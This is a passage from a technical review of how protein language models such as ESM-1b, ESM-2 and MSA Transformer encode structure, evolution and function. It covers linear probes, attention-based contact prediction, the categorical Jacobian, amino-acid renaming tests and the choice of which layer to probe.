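| 12 layers, 85 million weights | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| 34 layers, 669 million weights, less diverse data | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| 34 layers, 669 million weights, more diverse data | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| ESM-1b | 71.1 | 70.6 |

Pretraining raises scores almost 30 points above the untrained baseline. The scores hardly drop when the test proteins have folds absent from the probe's training data, so they cannot depend on the probe recognising a protein's family.

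The 23-point lead over the profile overstates ESM-1b's advantage, because a residue's profile, like a one-hot code, contains nothing about its neighbours, while ESM-1b's representation already combines information from neighbouring positions. When Rives and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a deep network that reads the whole chain, the profile scored 71.2% on another test set, almost the same as ESM-1b's 71.6%.

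Rives and colleagues also looked for amino-acid chemistry in the network's output weights, which contain one vector per amino acid. On a t-SNE map of these vectors, water-repelling amino acids lie together, as do those with ring-shaped side chains, and the map also reflects weight and charge. SeqVec produced a similar map. A map of twenty points is weak evidence, but the review *From conservation scores to language models* also reports that attention patterns in protein models correlate at 0.60 to 0.75 with the BLOSUM62 table of amino-acid replacements. This is expected, since amino acids that can replace each other occur in similar surroundings, and a network pretrained to fill in gaps therefore has to treat them similarly.

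To test for distant relationships, Rives and colleagues averaged each protein's vectors and found its ten nearest neighbours. At the superfamily level, they excluded members of the same family and checked whether the ten included another member of the superfamily. At the fold level, they excluded members of the same superfamily and looked for another protein with the same fold. They used HHblits, a standard search program that compares profiles, as the reference.

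| Method | Same superfamily | Same fold |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer, 34 layers | 0.527 | 0.481 |
| 6 layers | 0.878 | 0.653 |
| 34 layers, more diverse data | 0.931 | 0.639 |
| ESM-1b | 0.913 | 0.532 |
| HHblits | 0.965 | 0.584 |

The evidence that pretraining gives distantly related proteins similar representations is much stronger at the superfamily level, where the success rate rises from 53% to more than 90%, than at the fold level. Rives and colleagues emphasise that the trained networks match HHblits at the fold level, but the untrained network succeeds there almost half the time, probably because proteins with the same fold often have similar proportions of amino acids. ESM-1b, the best network for secondary structure, does only 5 percentage points better than the untrained network at the fold level.

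### From chemistry to domains

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, analysed every layer of eight ESM2 and AMPLIFY models to find which layers encode each of 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins. AMPLIFY is a variant of ESM2 with modified layers and a different training set, according to NVIDIA's *Amplify* model page. Basic chemical properties and short motifs were easiest to read from early layers, secondary structure from the next layers, and domains from the middle layers.

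The order matches the amount of context each property requires. An amino acid's charge requires none, a short motif requires a few neighbours, and a domain can span more than a hundred residues. Joeres and colleagues likewise observe that amino-acid composition is most accessible in the shallowest layers. They add that the last layer is again closely tied to amino-acid identity because the model must output an amino acid there.

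A property can appear long before the layer where it is easiest to read. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes individual units of ESM2 in words. In a 12-layer model, a unit in the second layer responds strongly to flagellins, the proteins that form the tails bacteria swim with, so information that separates this family from other proteins is already available there.

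The Mila researchers also found that pretraining data and compute had more effect than the number of weights on how well concepts could be read linearly. Data also mattered in Rives and colleagues' results for secondary structure, where their network with 85 million weights matched one with 669 million that was trained on less diverse sequences. A second Mila study also identifies the composition of the training data as a primary determinant of how protein models behave, and reports a trade-off between modelling structure and matching the natural distribution of sequences.

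Model size still matters over a wide enough range. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Single features matched 233 of 476 annotated concepts for ESM2 with 3 billion weights, and 72 or 95 for ESM2 with 8 million weights, depending on the type of autoencoder. A larger network also uses more compute for the same amount of training data, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of compute. It also counts only concepts that a single feature captures, whereas a linear probe can combine many directions.

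### Traces of evolution

A position is conserved if it has the same amino acid in nearly all related proteins, which often means a change there would do harm. Biologists normally need an alignment to measure conservation. *Embeddings from protein language models predict conservation and variant effects* reports that the vectors of ProtBert, ProtT5 and ESM-1b are enough to predict it from a single sequence. Combined with BLOSUM62 scores, the predictions also indicated which mutations affect a protein, without further fitting.

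Conservation is close to what these models learn in pretraining. One can measure it by the entropy of a column in the alignment,

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the share of sequences with amino acid a at that position. A conserved position has low entropy. A model that fills in hidden residues learns to output a probability for each amino acid at a position, and these probabilities should be concentrated on one amino acid where the position is conserved. Reading conservation from its vectors is therefore rather like reading ImageNet classes from a network trained on ImageNet. It confirms that the model has learned its task across many families.

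Protein language models also appear to give similar vectors to corresponding positions in related proteins. Rives and colleagues compared pairs of residues from the same protein family and found that, after training, aligned residues had more similar vectors than unaligned ones. This was true even when both residues were the same amino acid, so the vectors reflect more than amino-acid identity.

Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, studied MSA Transformer, which takes a whole alignment as input. Its row attention heads compare positions within a sequence, and its column attention heads compare the sequences at one position. Lupo and colleagues asked whether the column heads reflect the Hamming distance between two sequences, which is the share of aligned positions at which they differ.

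Each of the 12 layers has 12 column heads. Averaging each head's attention over all columns gives one value per head for every pair of sequences, and a logistic model predicts the distance between the two sequences from these values. R² on held-out sequences ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 across 15 protein families, each with its own logistic model. The weights were similar between families, with a mean correlation of 0.80 among the larger families, and the largest weights belonged to heads in early layers.

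Lupo and colleagues then trained one model on 12 families and tested it on the other three. Across all 15 families, its predictions correlated very highly with the true distances, but its median R² was only 0.6. R² was lower because the predictions had errors of scale, which depended on the number of sequences in the alignment. Column attention from a network with random weights did better than guessing but far worse than column attention from the trained network.

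The same few heads track Hamming distance in unrelated families. This is more interesting than the availability of the information, since Hamming distance is just the number of differences between two rows of the input. Some heads attend more to similar sequences and others to dissimilar ones. Both could help the model fill in a hidden amino acid, since a close relative often has the same one and a distant relative shows which alternatives are possible.

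Shared ancestry can also mislead, since two columns may vary together just because one branch of the family tree inherited both changes, even if the positions have no effect on each other. To test whether this affects MSA Transformer, Lupo and colleagues generated artificial alignments from Potts models, which specify how strongly each pair of positions interacts. They drew the sequences either independently or along a family tree, then tried to recover the strongest interactions. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect recovery.

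| Method | Independent sequences | With a family tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a new Potts model | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The Potts model does better than MSA Transformer on independent sequences, as expected, because a model of the same type generated them. When the sequences are related by a family tree, the Potts model's performance drops much more than MSA Transformer's, which suggests that MSA Transformer partly separates the effects of ancestry from those of interaction.

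### Motifs as directions

If a linear probe can detect a property, its weight vector gives a direction in the model's representation space. In *Automated Protein Motif Localization using Concept Activation Vectors*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) used such directions to find 69 motifs and domains, such as zinc fingers, in protein sequences. They worked with ESM-C, a successor to ESM2.

For each motif, they cut out short sequence windows containing it and windows of the same length from proteins that lack it. They ran each window through ESM-C as if it were a complete protein, averaged the residue vectors and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. To search a new protein, they slid a window along it and took the dot product of each averaged vector with the classifier's weight vector. High values mark likely locations of the motif. Averaging within a window avoids most of the dilution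 caused by averaging over a whole chain, and the probe cannot use information from the rest of the protein.

Shamail and McWhite tested ten randomly chosen proteins per motif. When a prediction had to cover at least half of the annotated motif to count as correct, 89% of the predictions were correct and the method found 81% of the motifs. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers kept exactly as many windows for each protein as it had annotated motifs, a number that is unknown in a real search.

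The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, fell from 0.85 to 0.59 when a prediction had to cover 80% of the motif. Much of this drop may come from the spacing of the windows, which start half a window length apart. The nearest window can be off by a quarter of its length, so it may cover only 75% of a motif as long as the window. Some of the apparent errors were gaps in the database. In one yeast protein, the method found a second RNA-binding domain that other tools had detected but the reference annotation lacked.

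ESM-C's vectors linearly separate these motifs from ordinary stretches of protein. A classifier on the amino-acid frequencies of each window might find some of the motifs too, so the results don't show how much the network contributes. Shamail and McWhite took their motifs from Pfam, a database that groups related stretches of protein into families, so a zinc-finger direction may represent what zinc fingers do or just their typical sequence.

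### Function or family?

The same ambiguity affects most probes for function. A probe can predict function just by recognising a protein's family, and protein models make this easy. Gujral and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyse a protein language model, and MIT News reports that the features most often encoded protein family and certain functions. The labels add to the problem, because databases often assign a protein's function based on its similarity to a better-studied relative.

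Three kinds of test protein would give different results for a probe that reads only family and one that reads only function:

| Test protein | Probe that reads family | Probe that reads function |
|---|---|---|
| Relative of training proteins, same function | Right | Right |
| Unrelated to training proteins with that function | Near chance | Right |
| Relative of training proteins, different function | Wrong | Right |

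A random split contains mostly proteins of the first kind, so it cannot distinguish the two probes. The other two kinds also occur in nature. Chymotrypsin and subtilisin both cut proteins using the same arrangement of three amino acids, but they evolved independently and have different folds. Lysozyme and alpha-lactalbumin are related, but lysozyme breaks down bacterial cell walls, while alpha-lactalbumin helps make milk sugar.

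Splitting proteins by sequence similarity still leaves distant relatives of test proteins in the training set, and pretrained networks are good at recognising those. In a test by Rives and colleagues, ESM-1b placed a member of the same superfamily but a different family among a protein's ten nearest neighbours 91% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained network. A probe can then copy that relative's function even if the two sequences have little in common, and this shortcut also inflates the apparent benefit of pretraining. For cell location, Heinzinger and colleagues used a dataset clustered at 30% similarity, which does not rule out the shortcut.

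Holding out whole superfamilies, as Rives and colleagues did for secondary structure, removes most of a probe's ability to predict function from ancestry. This test works only for functions that occur in several superfamilies. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the network might encode the same function in different directions for different superfamilies. Researchers should therefore also report how well copying the label of the closest relative found by HHblits predicts function. If a probe does no better than this baseline, it gives no evidence that the network represents more than ancestry.

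Comparing variants of one protein avoids the problem, since they all belong to the same family. The Mila researchers did something similar with phosphomimics, mutations that imitate an attached phosphate group, usually by introducing a negatively charged amino acid. They could distinguish active from inactive mutants using the models' vectors. Family membership is unlikely to explain this result, but charge might. If the inactive mutants had an uncharged amino acid at the same position, as is common in such experiments, a probe could separate the two groups using only the identity of the new amino acid.

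## Do protein language models know which residues touch?

A residue's secondary structure depends largely on its neighbours in the chain, whereas a contact can join two residues that are hundreds of positions apart. Predicting contacts therefore tests whether a network relates distant parts of a protein. Since 2020, researchers have read contacts from protein language models in several ways, and the best results match or beat those of older methods that need an alignment. Researchers disagree about how the networks do this. A network might infer contacts from coevolution, as the older methods do, or it might recognise sequence patterns memorised in training.

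### Attention heads that link contacts

Vig and colleagues tested whether attention heads give large weights to pairs of residues in contact. For each head, they took all pairs with a weight above 0.3 in 5,000 proteins and calculated the share that were contacts. They also calculated how often the residue receiving the attention belonged to a binding site. The table shows the highest share for any single head in each of five networks.

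| Network | Contacts (%) | Binding sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| ProtAlbert | 55.7 | over 50 |
| ProtBert | 58.5 | 50.7 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 63.2 | 45.6 |
| ProtXLNet | 44.5 | 15.1 |
| All pairs or positions | 1.3 | 4.8 |

Picking the best of several hundred heads favours those that score well by chance, but the differences from the background remained highly significant after correcting for the number of heads. Vig and colleagues also tried networks with random weights as a baseline. No attention weight in those networks exceeded 0.3, so they shuffled the trained networks' attention weights instead. Shuffling gives a chance level but does not show what the untrained architecture could do.

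The measure counts only attention weights above 0.3. A residue's weights sum to 1, so at most three can exceed this threshold, and a head needed only 100 residue pairs above it across the whole dataset to be eligible. A head can therefore score 63% and still miss most of a protein's contacts.

Vig and colleagues suggest that heads attend to binding sites because these sites change little in evolution and so help to characterise a protein. But at least one head may simply be picking out cysteines, which often hold metal ions in place and so are often part of binding sites. This TapeBert head directs almost half of its attention to binding sites and 83% to cysteine, which makes up only 1.3% of residues. A baseline that predicts binding sites from amino acid type alone would show how much of the result this can't explain.

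Vig and colleagues also trained probes to predict contacts from each layer of TapeBert. One probe used the products and differences of the two residues' vectors, and another used the attention weights of all heads in the layer. Contacts became gradually easier to decode from the vectors over many layers, but were decodable from attention mainly in the last one or two. The two results are compatible because a residue's vector accumulates the output of all earlier layers, while attention weights describe only how one layer mixes information.

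### A regression on attention maps

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, combined all the heads of a network into one contact predictor. They first made each head's attention map symmetric, since the attention from residue i to residue j can differ from the attention from j to i. They then applied the average product correction, which older coevolution methods also use:

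corrected Fᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − FᵢFⱼ / F

Here Fᵢⱼ is the score of a pair, Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the sums of row i and column j, and F is the sum of the whole map. The correction removes the part of a score that comes from residues with high scores everywhere. Suppose the map sums to 100, residues A and B have totals of 20 each, and residues C and D have totals of 5 each. The pair A–B scores 4.5 and the pair C–D scores 1.5. From the totals alone, we would expect 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 for A–B and 5 × 5 / 100 = 0.25 for C–D. Subtracting these values gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 1.25, so C–D now ranks higher.

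A logistic regression then turns the corrected scores aₕ of all heads h into a probability for each pair:

p(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₕaₕ))

ESM-1b has 660 heads, so the regression has 661 weights. Rao and colleagues fitted them on 20 proteins of known structure, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes a weight to zero unless it clearly helps, and only 102 heads kept a non-zero weight.

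The main comparison was with Gremlin, a standard coevolution method that fits a Potts model to the alignment of one protein family. For each pair of positions, a Potts model has a 20 by 20 table of couplings, which describe how strongly each combination of amino acids is favoured or avoided. Gremlin condenses each table into one score, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and applies the average product correction. The results below are the precision of the top L/2 long-range pairs on 14,842 test proteins.

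| Method | Precision (%) |
|---|---|
| TapeBert | 14.0 |
| ESM-1, 6 layers | 16.7 |
| ESM-1, 34 layers | 44.6 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 45.0 |
| ESM-1b | 53.3 |
| Gremlin, alignments from ESM's training sequences | 43.1 |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 52.2 |

ESM-1b needs only a single sequence as input, yet it predicts contacts clearly better than Gremlin when both draw on the same set of sequences, and slightly better when Gremlin has more. TapeBert does badly on this test, although Vig and colleagues found that 44.7% of the strong attention in its best head fell on contacts. They counted only the pairs on which a head concentrated its attention, and they included pairs closer together in the sequence, whereas the regression must predict a fixed number of long-range pairs for every protein.

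The regression contributes little to ESM-1b's 53.3%. The model's single best head reaches 38.1%, and a plain average of its ten best heads reaches 49.4%. Fitting the regression on one protein gives 50.6%, though the result varies a lot with the protein chosen. Rao and colleagues also fitted it without any known structures, using Gremlin's top predictions as labels, and got 51.3%. The same regression gets only 14.0% from TapeBert, so most of ESM-1b's score must come from what it learned in pretraining.

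The residue vectors also contain contact information, but a probe needs far more labeled examples to read it from them than from attention. On 15 difficult test domains, Rao and colleagues compared the regression on attention with a bilinear probe, which multiplies two projections of the vectors. Trained on 20 proteins, the bilinear probe had a precision of 11.2% for the top L pairs, compared with 18.6% for the regression. With 14,257 training proteins, it reached 20.1%.

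Some of ESM-1b's apparent errors were real contacts. In a protein that works as a pair of identical chains, the model predicted contacts that do not exist within one chain but do exist between the two. A model that had learned which residues constrain each other in evolution would make this mistake, because coevolution does not indicate which chain a residue's partner belongs to.

### The categorical Jacobian

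Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, developed a method that needs no known structures at all and doesn't use attention. It measures how substituting one residue changes the network's predictions elsewhere:

1. Run the protein through the network and record the logits, which are the 20 scores that the network gives the amino acids at each position before the softmax.
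2. Replace the residue at position i with amino acid a and run the network again. The change in the logit of amino acid b at position j is J[i, a, j, b].
3. Repeat this for every position and every amino acid. The result, called the categorical Jacobian, contains a 20 by 20 table for each pair of positions.
4. Centre each table so that its rows and columns average zero, and average the effect of i on j with that of j on i.
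5. Reduce each table to one score by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and apply the average product correction.

A protein of 200 residues requires 3,800 substitutions and yields 16 million numbers, which the last step reduces to a 200 by 200 map.

Consider an invented case with only two amino acids, lysine (K) and glutamate (E), which have opposite charges and attract each other. The protein has K at position 30 and E at position 75, and the two touch. Replacing K with E at position 30 makes E less likely at position 75 and K more likely:

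| Position 30 | Logit of E at 75 | Logit of K at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| K (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| E | −3 | +3 |

Centring turns the entries into 1.5 and −1.5 in the first row and −1.5 and 1.5 in the second, so the score is √(4 × 1.5²) = 3. If the substitution had instead raised both logits by 3, centring would have left only zeros. The score therefore reflects which amino acids go together and is unaffected by general shifts in the logits.

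For a Potts model, the same procedure returns the couplings exactly, so Zhang and colleagues could compare a language model with a coevolution model entry by entry. The couplings from ESM-2 became more similar to those from alignments as ESM-2 grew, up to about 150 million weights. On 1,431 proteins, the precision of the top L/2 predicted long-range contacts was 0.80 for the Jacobian of the 3-billion-weight ESM-2, 0.67 for a coevolution model fitted to alignments, and 0.87 for a contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention maps. These figures are not comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues used different proteins and counted residues up to 10 ångströms apart as contacts.

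### Stored motifs or folding physics?

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for this precision. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, stored a separate coevolution model for every protein family, or stored statistics for pairs of short sequence motifs that occur in many families.

They tested the first explanation with isoforms, which are versions of a protein that cells make from the same gene by joining different segments. One isoform of myoglobin lacks two helices that normally cover a group of water-repelling residues. With these residues exposed to water, the rest of the protein is unlikely to keep its shape. But ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted almost the same shape as in the complete protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. Results were similar for many of the 18 isoforms tested, and two other predictors made the same error.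 A model of folding physics should have predicted a different or unfolded structure. However, nobody has measured the true shapes of these isoforms, and ESMFold's training included known structures, so part of the error may come from that training and not from ESM-2. ESM-2 also predicts structure more accurately for proteins with many relatives in its training data, which is further evidence against learned physics.

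To choose between the other two explanations, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein from ESM-2 except two 11-residue segments that touch. They then gradually revealed the residues next to the segments and checked when the trained contact predictor found the contact again. It recovered half of the contacts once about 16 residues on each side were visible for segments close together in the chain, and about 30 for segments more than 100 positions apart. Revealing neighbouring residues was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing the same number at random places.

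Contacts often returned suddenly. In the protein SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 flanking residues on each side, and the complete contact with 14. Of the pairs whose contacts returned, 64% to 82%, depending on their distance, regained more than half of the original signal from one additional residue. This looks more like recognising a pattern than gradually working out a structure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics of paired motifs, but they acknowledge that the visible flanks might also have helped it identify the whole protein.

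They also calculate that storing a 20 by 20 table for every pair of positions in 20,000 families, with an average length of 256 residues, would take 261 billion numbers, but only 4 billion if each residue interacts with about four others. ESM-2 improves little beyond around 3 billion weights. The match is suggestive at best, since a network need not use one weight for each of these numbers, and motifs shared between families would take less space to store.

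### Proteins outside the training data

If contact prediction depends on stored patterns, it should be less accurate for proteins unlike those in the training data. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, tested this while comparing the Jacobian with a simpler method. The simpler method averages the corrected maps of the ten ESM-2 attention heads that individually best predicted the contacts of ten proteins. It takes one run of the network per protein, whereas the Jacobian takes about 19 per residue.

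Thorstenson collected protein structures released after ESM-2's training data and removed every protein with a close match in a large sequence database. This left 56 of 553 proteins, of which 39 were long enough to use. He used ten to choose attention heads and the other 29 for testing. The table compares these results with results on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Both sets of results are for the version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights.

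| Method | Older benchmark | 29 leakage-free proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten heads | 0.762 | 0.459 |
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| Average of all 660 heads | – | 0.163 |

Averaging ten attention heads beats the Jacobian by 9 points on the leakage-free proteins. It also beats the Jacobian by 6 to 9 points on a larger ESM-2, ESM-1b and ProtT5, though each test used the same 29 proteins. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because averaging needs ten labelled proteins to choose the heads, while the Jacobian uses no labels. Without selected heads, averaging is far worse than the Jacobian. Adding the Jacobian's scores to those of the selected heads brought no improvement, so the two methods probably use largely the same information.

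Choosing the heads matters more than weighting them, as in Rao and colleagues' experiments. A regression fitted on 50 proteins scored 0.457 on the 29 proteins, about the same as the plain average. The average product correction changed the results by less than half a point, perhaps because ESM-2's contact heads have little background to remove.

Both methods lost 30 to 36 points between the older benchmark and the leakage-free proteins. Thorstenson treats this as an upper limit on the effect of leakage, because the newer proteins are also harder. The filter adds to the difficulty by keeping only proteins without close relatives in the database, which gives a network less opportunity to learn how their residues vary together. The two benchmarks also use different atoms to measure the distance between residues. Running a coevolution method such as Gremlin on both sets would help separate these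 causes.

Both methods failed on two left-to-right models, ProGen2-xlarge and ProGen2-large. On ProGen2-xlarge, averaging ten heads scored 0.112 on the older benchmark, and a version of the Jacobian that measures changes in the residue vectors scored 0.056. Scores on ProGen2-large were below 0.03. The cause is not obvious, because a head in a left-to-right model can still link a residue to an earlier one that it touches. The ProGen2 models also differ from the others in training data and architecture, and Thorstenson tested no other left-to-right models. The results do not rule out that a probe trained on the residue vectors could decode contacts.

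### Renaming the amino acids

A network could predict contacts with high precision either by computing them from coevolution or by recognising particular amino acids in particular places. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, proposed a test that separates the two. They renamed every amino acid as another one, in the same way across all sequences of a family. The invented alignment below has three sequences of four residues.

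| Sequence | Original | Random renaming | Renaming within chemical groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K L G E | W D K P | R V G D |
| 2 | E L G K | P D K W | D V G R |
| 3 | K V G E | W C K P | R L G D |

In the original, positions 1 and 4 always change together: when one is K, the other is E. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for positions 1 and 2 and zero for any pair that includes the constant position 3. The random renaming replaces K with W, E with P, L with D, V with C and G with K. Now when position 1 or 4 is W, the other is P, and every pair of positions has the same mutual information as before. A method that uses only which positions vary together must therefore predict the same contacts.

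Batra and Keluskar proved that renaming the amino acids does not change a Potts model's contact scores, provided that the fitting procedure treats all amino acids alike and gaps keep their symbol. Renaming only reorders the rows and columns of each 20 by 20 table of couplings, so the sum of the squared entries stays the same, as does every score derived from it.

In the last column of the table, amino acids swap names only with chemically similar ones. K becomes R, which is also positively charged, and E becomes D, which is also negatively charged. L and V swap names because both repel water. G has no close counterpart and keeps its name.

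Batra and Keluskar measured how many of a network's top L/2 contacts it predicted again after the renaming. They extracted ESM-2's contacts using the Jacobian. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 2%.

| Model | 2 amino acids, random (%) | 10 amino acids, random (%) | All 20, random (%) | Within groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million weights | 70.2 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 65.5 |
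| MSA Transformer | 77.5 | 24.4 | 14.7 | 53.6 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million weights | 55.9 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 41.4 |
| Potts model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ESM-2 results are averages over nine proteins, while MSA Transformer was tested on four and AMPLIFY on three. On ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053 after random renaming, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316. A contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention maps failed in the same way as the Jacobian, keeping 2.8% of its contacts after random renaming and 79.3% after renaming within groups.

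Renaming within groups changes only 15 amino acids, because five have no similar partner, but this does not explain the difference. When both types of renaming changed ten amino acids, ESM-2 kept 68.4% of its contacts after renaming within groups and 10.0% after random renaming. In the protein cytochrome c, renaming within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and left 69.9% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions left 1.3%. Protein G was an exception, keeping only 7.1% of its contacts after renaming within groups.

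### Are renamed proteins merely unfamiliar?

One objection is that proteins with randomly renamed amino acids look like nothing in nature. A network trained on English would also fail on a text whose letters had been consistently swapped, even though the grammar would be the same.

Batra and Keluskar measured unfamiliarity as the drop in the log-probability that ESM-2 assigned to the residues. ESM-2 tended to keep fewer contacts on less familiar sequences (the drop and the overlap had a correlation of −0.70). But in random renaming, the drop stopped growing after six amino acids had been renamed, while the overlap continued to fall from 35.4% to 1.5%. In renaming within groups, the drop kept growing while the overlap stayed above 65%. A regression on unfamiliarity explained 49% of the variance in overlap, and adding the type of renaming raised this to 62%. They conclude that unfamiliarity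 alone does not account for the failure.

The levelling-off is weak evidence. Once ESM-2 no longer recognises a sequence, its predictions may fall back on general amino-acid frequencies, which leaves the log-probability little room to drop further, even though additional changes could still remove the last recognisable fragments. The result for renaming within groups is more convincing, because ESM-2 assigns these sequences lower and lower probability but still predicts most of the contacts. However, swaps between similar amino acids are also the most common in evolution, so these sequences resemble distant relatives of the original protein. A network that recognises motifs would be expected to predict most of their contacts too.

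The objection is largely compatible with Batra and Keluskar's conclusion that networks depend on the identities of the amino acids, a dependence they call alphabet anchoring. A network that recognises familiar motifs also depends on those identities.

The comparison with the Potts model has a more serious weakness. Batra and Keluskar fitted a new Potts model to each renamed alignment, so it could learn the new names, while ESM-2 kept the weights it had learned from natural proteins. A fair comparison would retrain ESM-2 on a renamed database. An untrained network has no information about which letter stands for which amino acid, so the retrained network should predict the same contacts as the original, apart from random variation between training runs. Batra and Keluskar accept that such a network might pass their test and limit their claim to the published models.

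Results from MSA Transformer partly address this criticism. The model's input is the whole renamed alignment, which contains all the covariation that the Potts model uses, yet it keeps only 14.7% of its contacts. Its predictions must therefore depend heavily on amino acid names even when covariation is available. It may also use some covariation directly, since 14.7% is still well above chance.

### Coevolution or memorised patterns?

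Failing the renaming test rules out only the explanation that the network calculates contacts from patterns of variation, regardless of which amino acids vary. This was never likely for ESM-2, because it receives a single sequence and has no variation to examine. A perfect model of folding physics would also fail the test, because a protein with randomly exchanged amino acids would almost certainly not fold into its original shape. A network that had stored coevolution statistics for K and E would fail too, because it could not retrieve them once those residues were renamed W and P.

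Coevolution and memorised patterns are also compatible explanations, because ESM-2 can learn coevolution during training and store it in its weights. Its couplings resemble those of models fitted to alignments, which supports this account. Unlike a Potts model, ESM-2 must recognise a sequence before it can apply what it has stored. This would explain why contacts return suddenly when a few more residues become visible and why they are lost after random renaming.

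ESM-2 must have memorised more than whole proteins and their close relatives. On Thorstenson's 29 proteins, 46% of the contacts the ten heads predicted were correct, far more than random guessing would achieve. Motifs shared between unrelated families could explain this, as could distant relatives with the same fold, which his filter does not remove.

A contact probe's precision shows that contacts can be decoded from the network, and the small number of labels needed shows that the network learned most of the relevant information in pretraining. Different mechanisms could give the same precision on natural proteins, so precision alone does not show how the network obtains the contacts. Experiments that hide or rename parts of the input narrow down the possibilities, but only interventions on the attention heads can test whether ESM-2 relies on those heads to predict amino acids.

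## Which layer should be probed?

Most probes read a single layer, usually the last. The last layer suits a network, such as ResNet-50, that was trained on the same task the probe tests, because training makes the classes linearly separable in the last block. This reason doesn't apply to protein language models. Their last layer has to produce probabilities for 20 amino acids, and a property that doesn't help with this can become harder for a probe to read just before the output.

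### Thirteen protein models, layer by layer

In August 2026, Joeres and colleagues published the broadest test of this habit for proteins. Their 13 models range from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Nine read the sequence in both directions and four from left to right. Twelve of the 15 tasks concern whole proteins, such as predicting whether a mutant of a fluorescent protein still glows, which fold a protein has, or at what temperature it melts. The other three concern individual residues. Two of them are predicting secondary structure, with three or eight classes, and the third is predicting which residues bind small molecules. Only ten models were tested on the residue tasks, because the output of two was too large to store and one merges several residues into one unit. This gives 186 combinations of model and task.

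The last layer was best in 39 of these combinations (21%) with linear probes and in 16% with nearest-neighbour probes. The best layer was usually similar for the two kinds of probe, with a median difference of two layers.

Counting wins makes the last layer look worse than it is, because a layer that trails by 0.001 counts as beaten. In about 30 more combinations, the linear probe on the last layer came within about 0.01 of the best score. The size of the gap matters more than the number of wins, and it varies greatly. The table compares the best and last layers of two models of similar size, using linear probes. Melting temperature is scored by Pearson correlation and the rest by Matthews correlation.

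| Task | ESM-2 650M, best | ESM-2 650M, last | ESM-C 600M, best | ESM-C 600M, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant glows or not | 0.815 | 0.435 | 0.837 | 0.310 |
| Fold | 0.851 | 0.778 | 0.843 | 0.217 |
| Location in the cell (10 classes) | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.577 | 0.470 |
| Melting temperature | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.784 |
| Secondary structure (3 classes) | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.787 |
| Residues that bind small molecules | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.350 | 0.336 |

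The two models encode a protein's fold almost equally well at their best layers, but comparing them at their last layers would suggest that ESM-C hardly encodes it. ESM-C's score also falls with a nearest-neighbour probe, from 0.806 to 0.301, so the drop isn't caused by the linear probe. Joeres and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at their best layers.

Some low scores come from the probe rather than the layer. On a dataset of small, mostly artificial proteins, a linear probe's predictions of stability from the last layer of ESM-2 650M had a correlation of −0.168 with the true values. The regression probably failed, since a layer with no information about stability would give a correlation near 0, and a nearest-neighbour probe on the same layer reached 0.684.

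For most whole-protein tasks, scores rise over the first few layers, peak between 10% and 90% of the depth, and then decline. For residue tasks, scores improve through almost all the layers. For secondary structure, using the last layer lowered scores by at most 0.006 for the eight bidirectional models tested, and by 0.016 to 0.042 for the two left-to-right models. A plausible reason for the larger drop is that the last layer of a left-to-right model is used to predict the next residue, and so represents the current one less well.

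Melting temperature and species of origin are large exceptions to the division between residues and whole proteins. The last layer was never the best in the 52 combinations for fold, superfamily and the two fluorescence tasks, but it was the best in 15 of the 26 for melting temperature and species. Both of these properties depend partly on amino-acid composition. Since the last layer's vectors are used to predict amino acids, averaging them over the chain gives something close to the composition. The last layer can therefore suit a whole-protein task that depends on composition.

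### Moving the peak by changing the objective

Joeres and colleagues attribute the decline in late layers to a mismatch between the pretraining objective and the probed task, and they tested this explanation in three steps.

They first probed each layer for the pretraining objective. They hid 15% of the residues in 10,000 proteins and trained linear probes on each layer of the ESM-2 models to predict the hidden amino acids. For ProGen2, the probes predicted the next amino acid after a random cut. In both families the error fell almost steadily with depth, so the late layers were still improving at the pretraining task even where they got worse at predicting properties of whole proteins.

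Next they fine-tuned ESM-2 150M on six tasks, continuing to train all its weights with each task's labels. Linear probes on the fine-tuned models improved from nearly every layer to the next, as in ResNet-50. When they tested the fine-tuned models on hidden amino acids again, the layers had become worse at identifying them.

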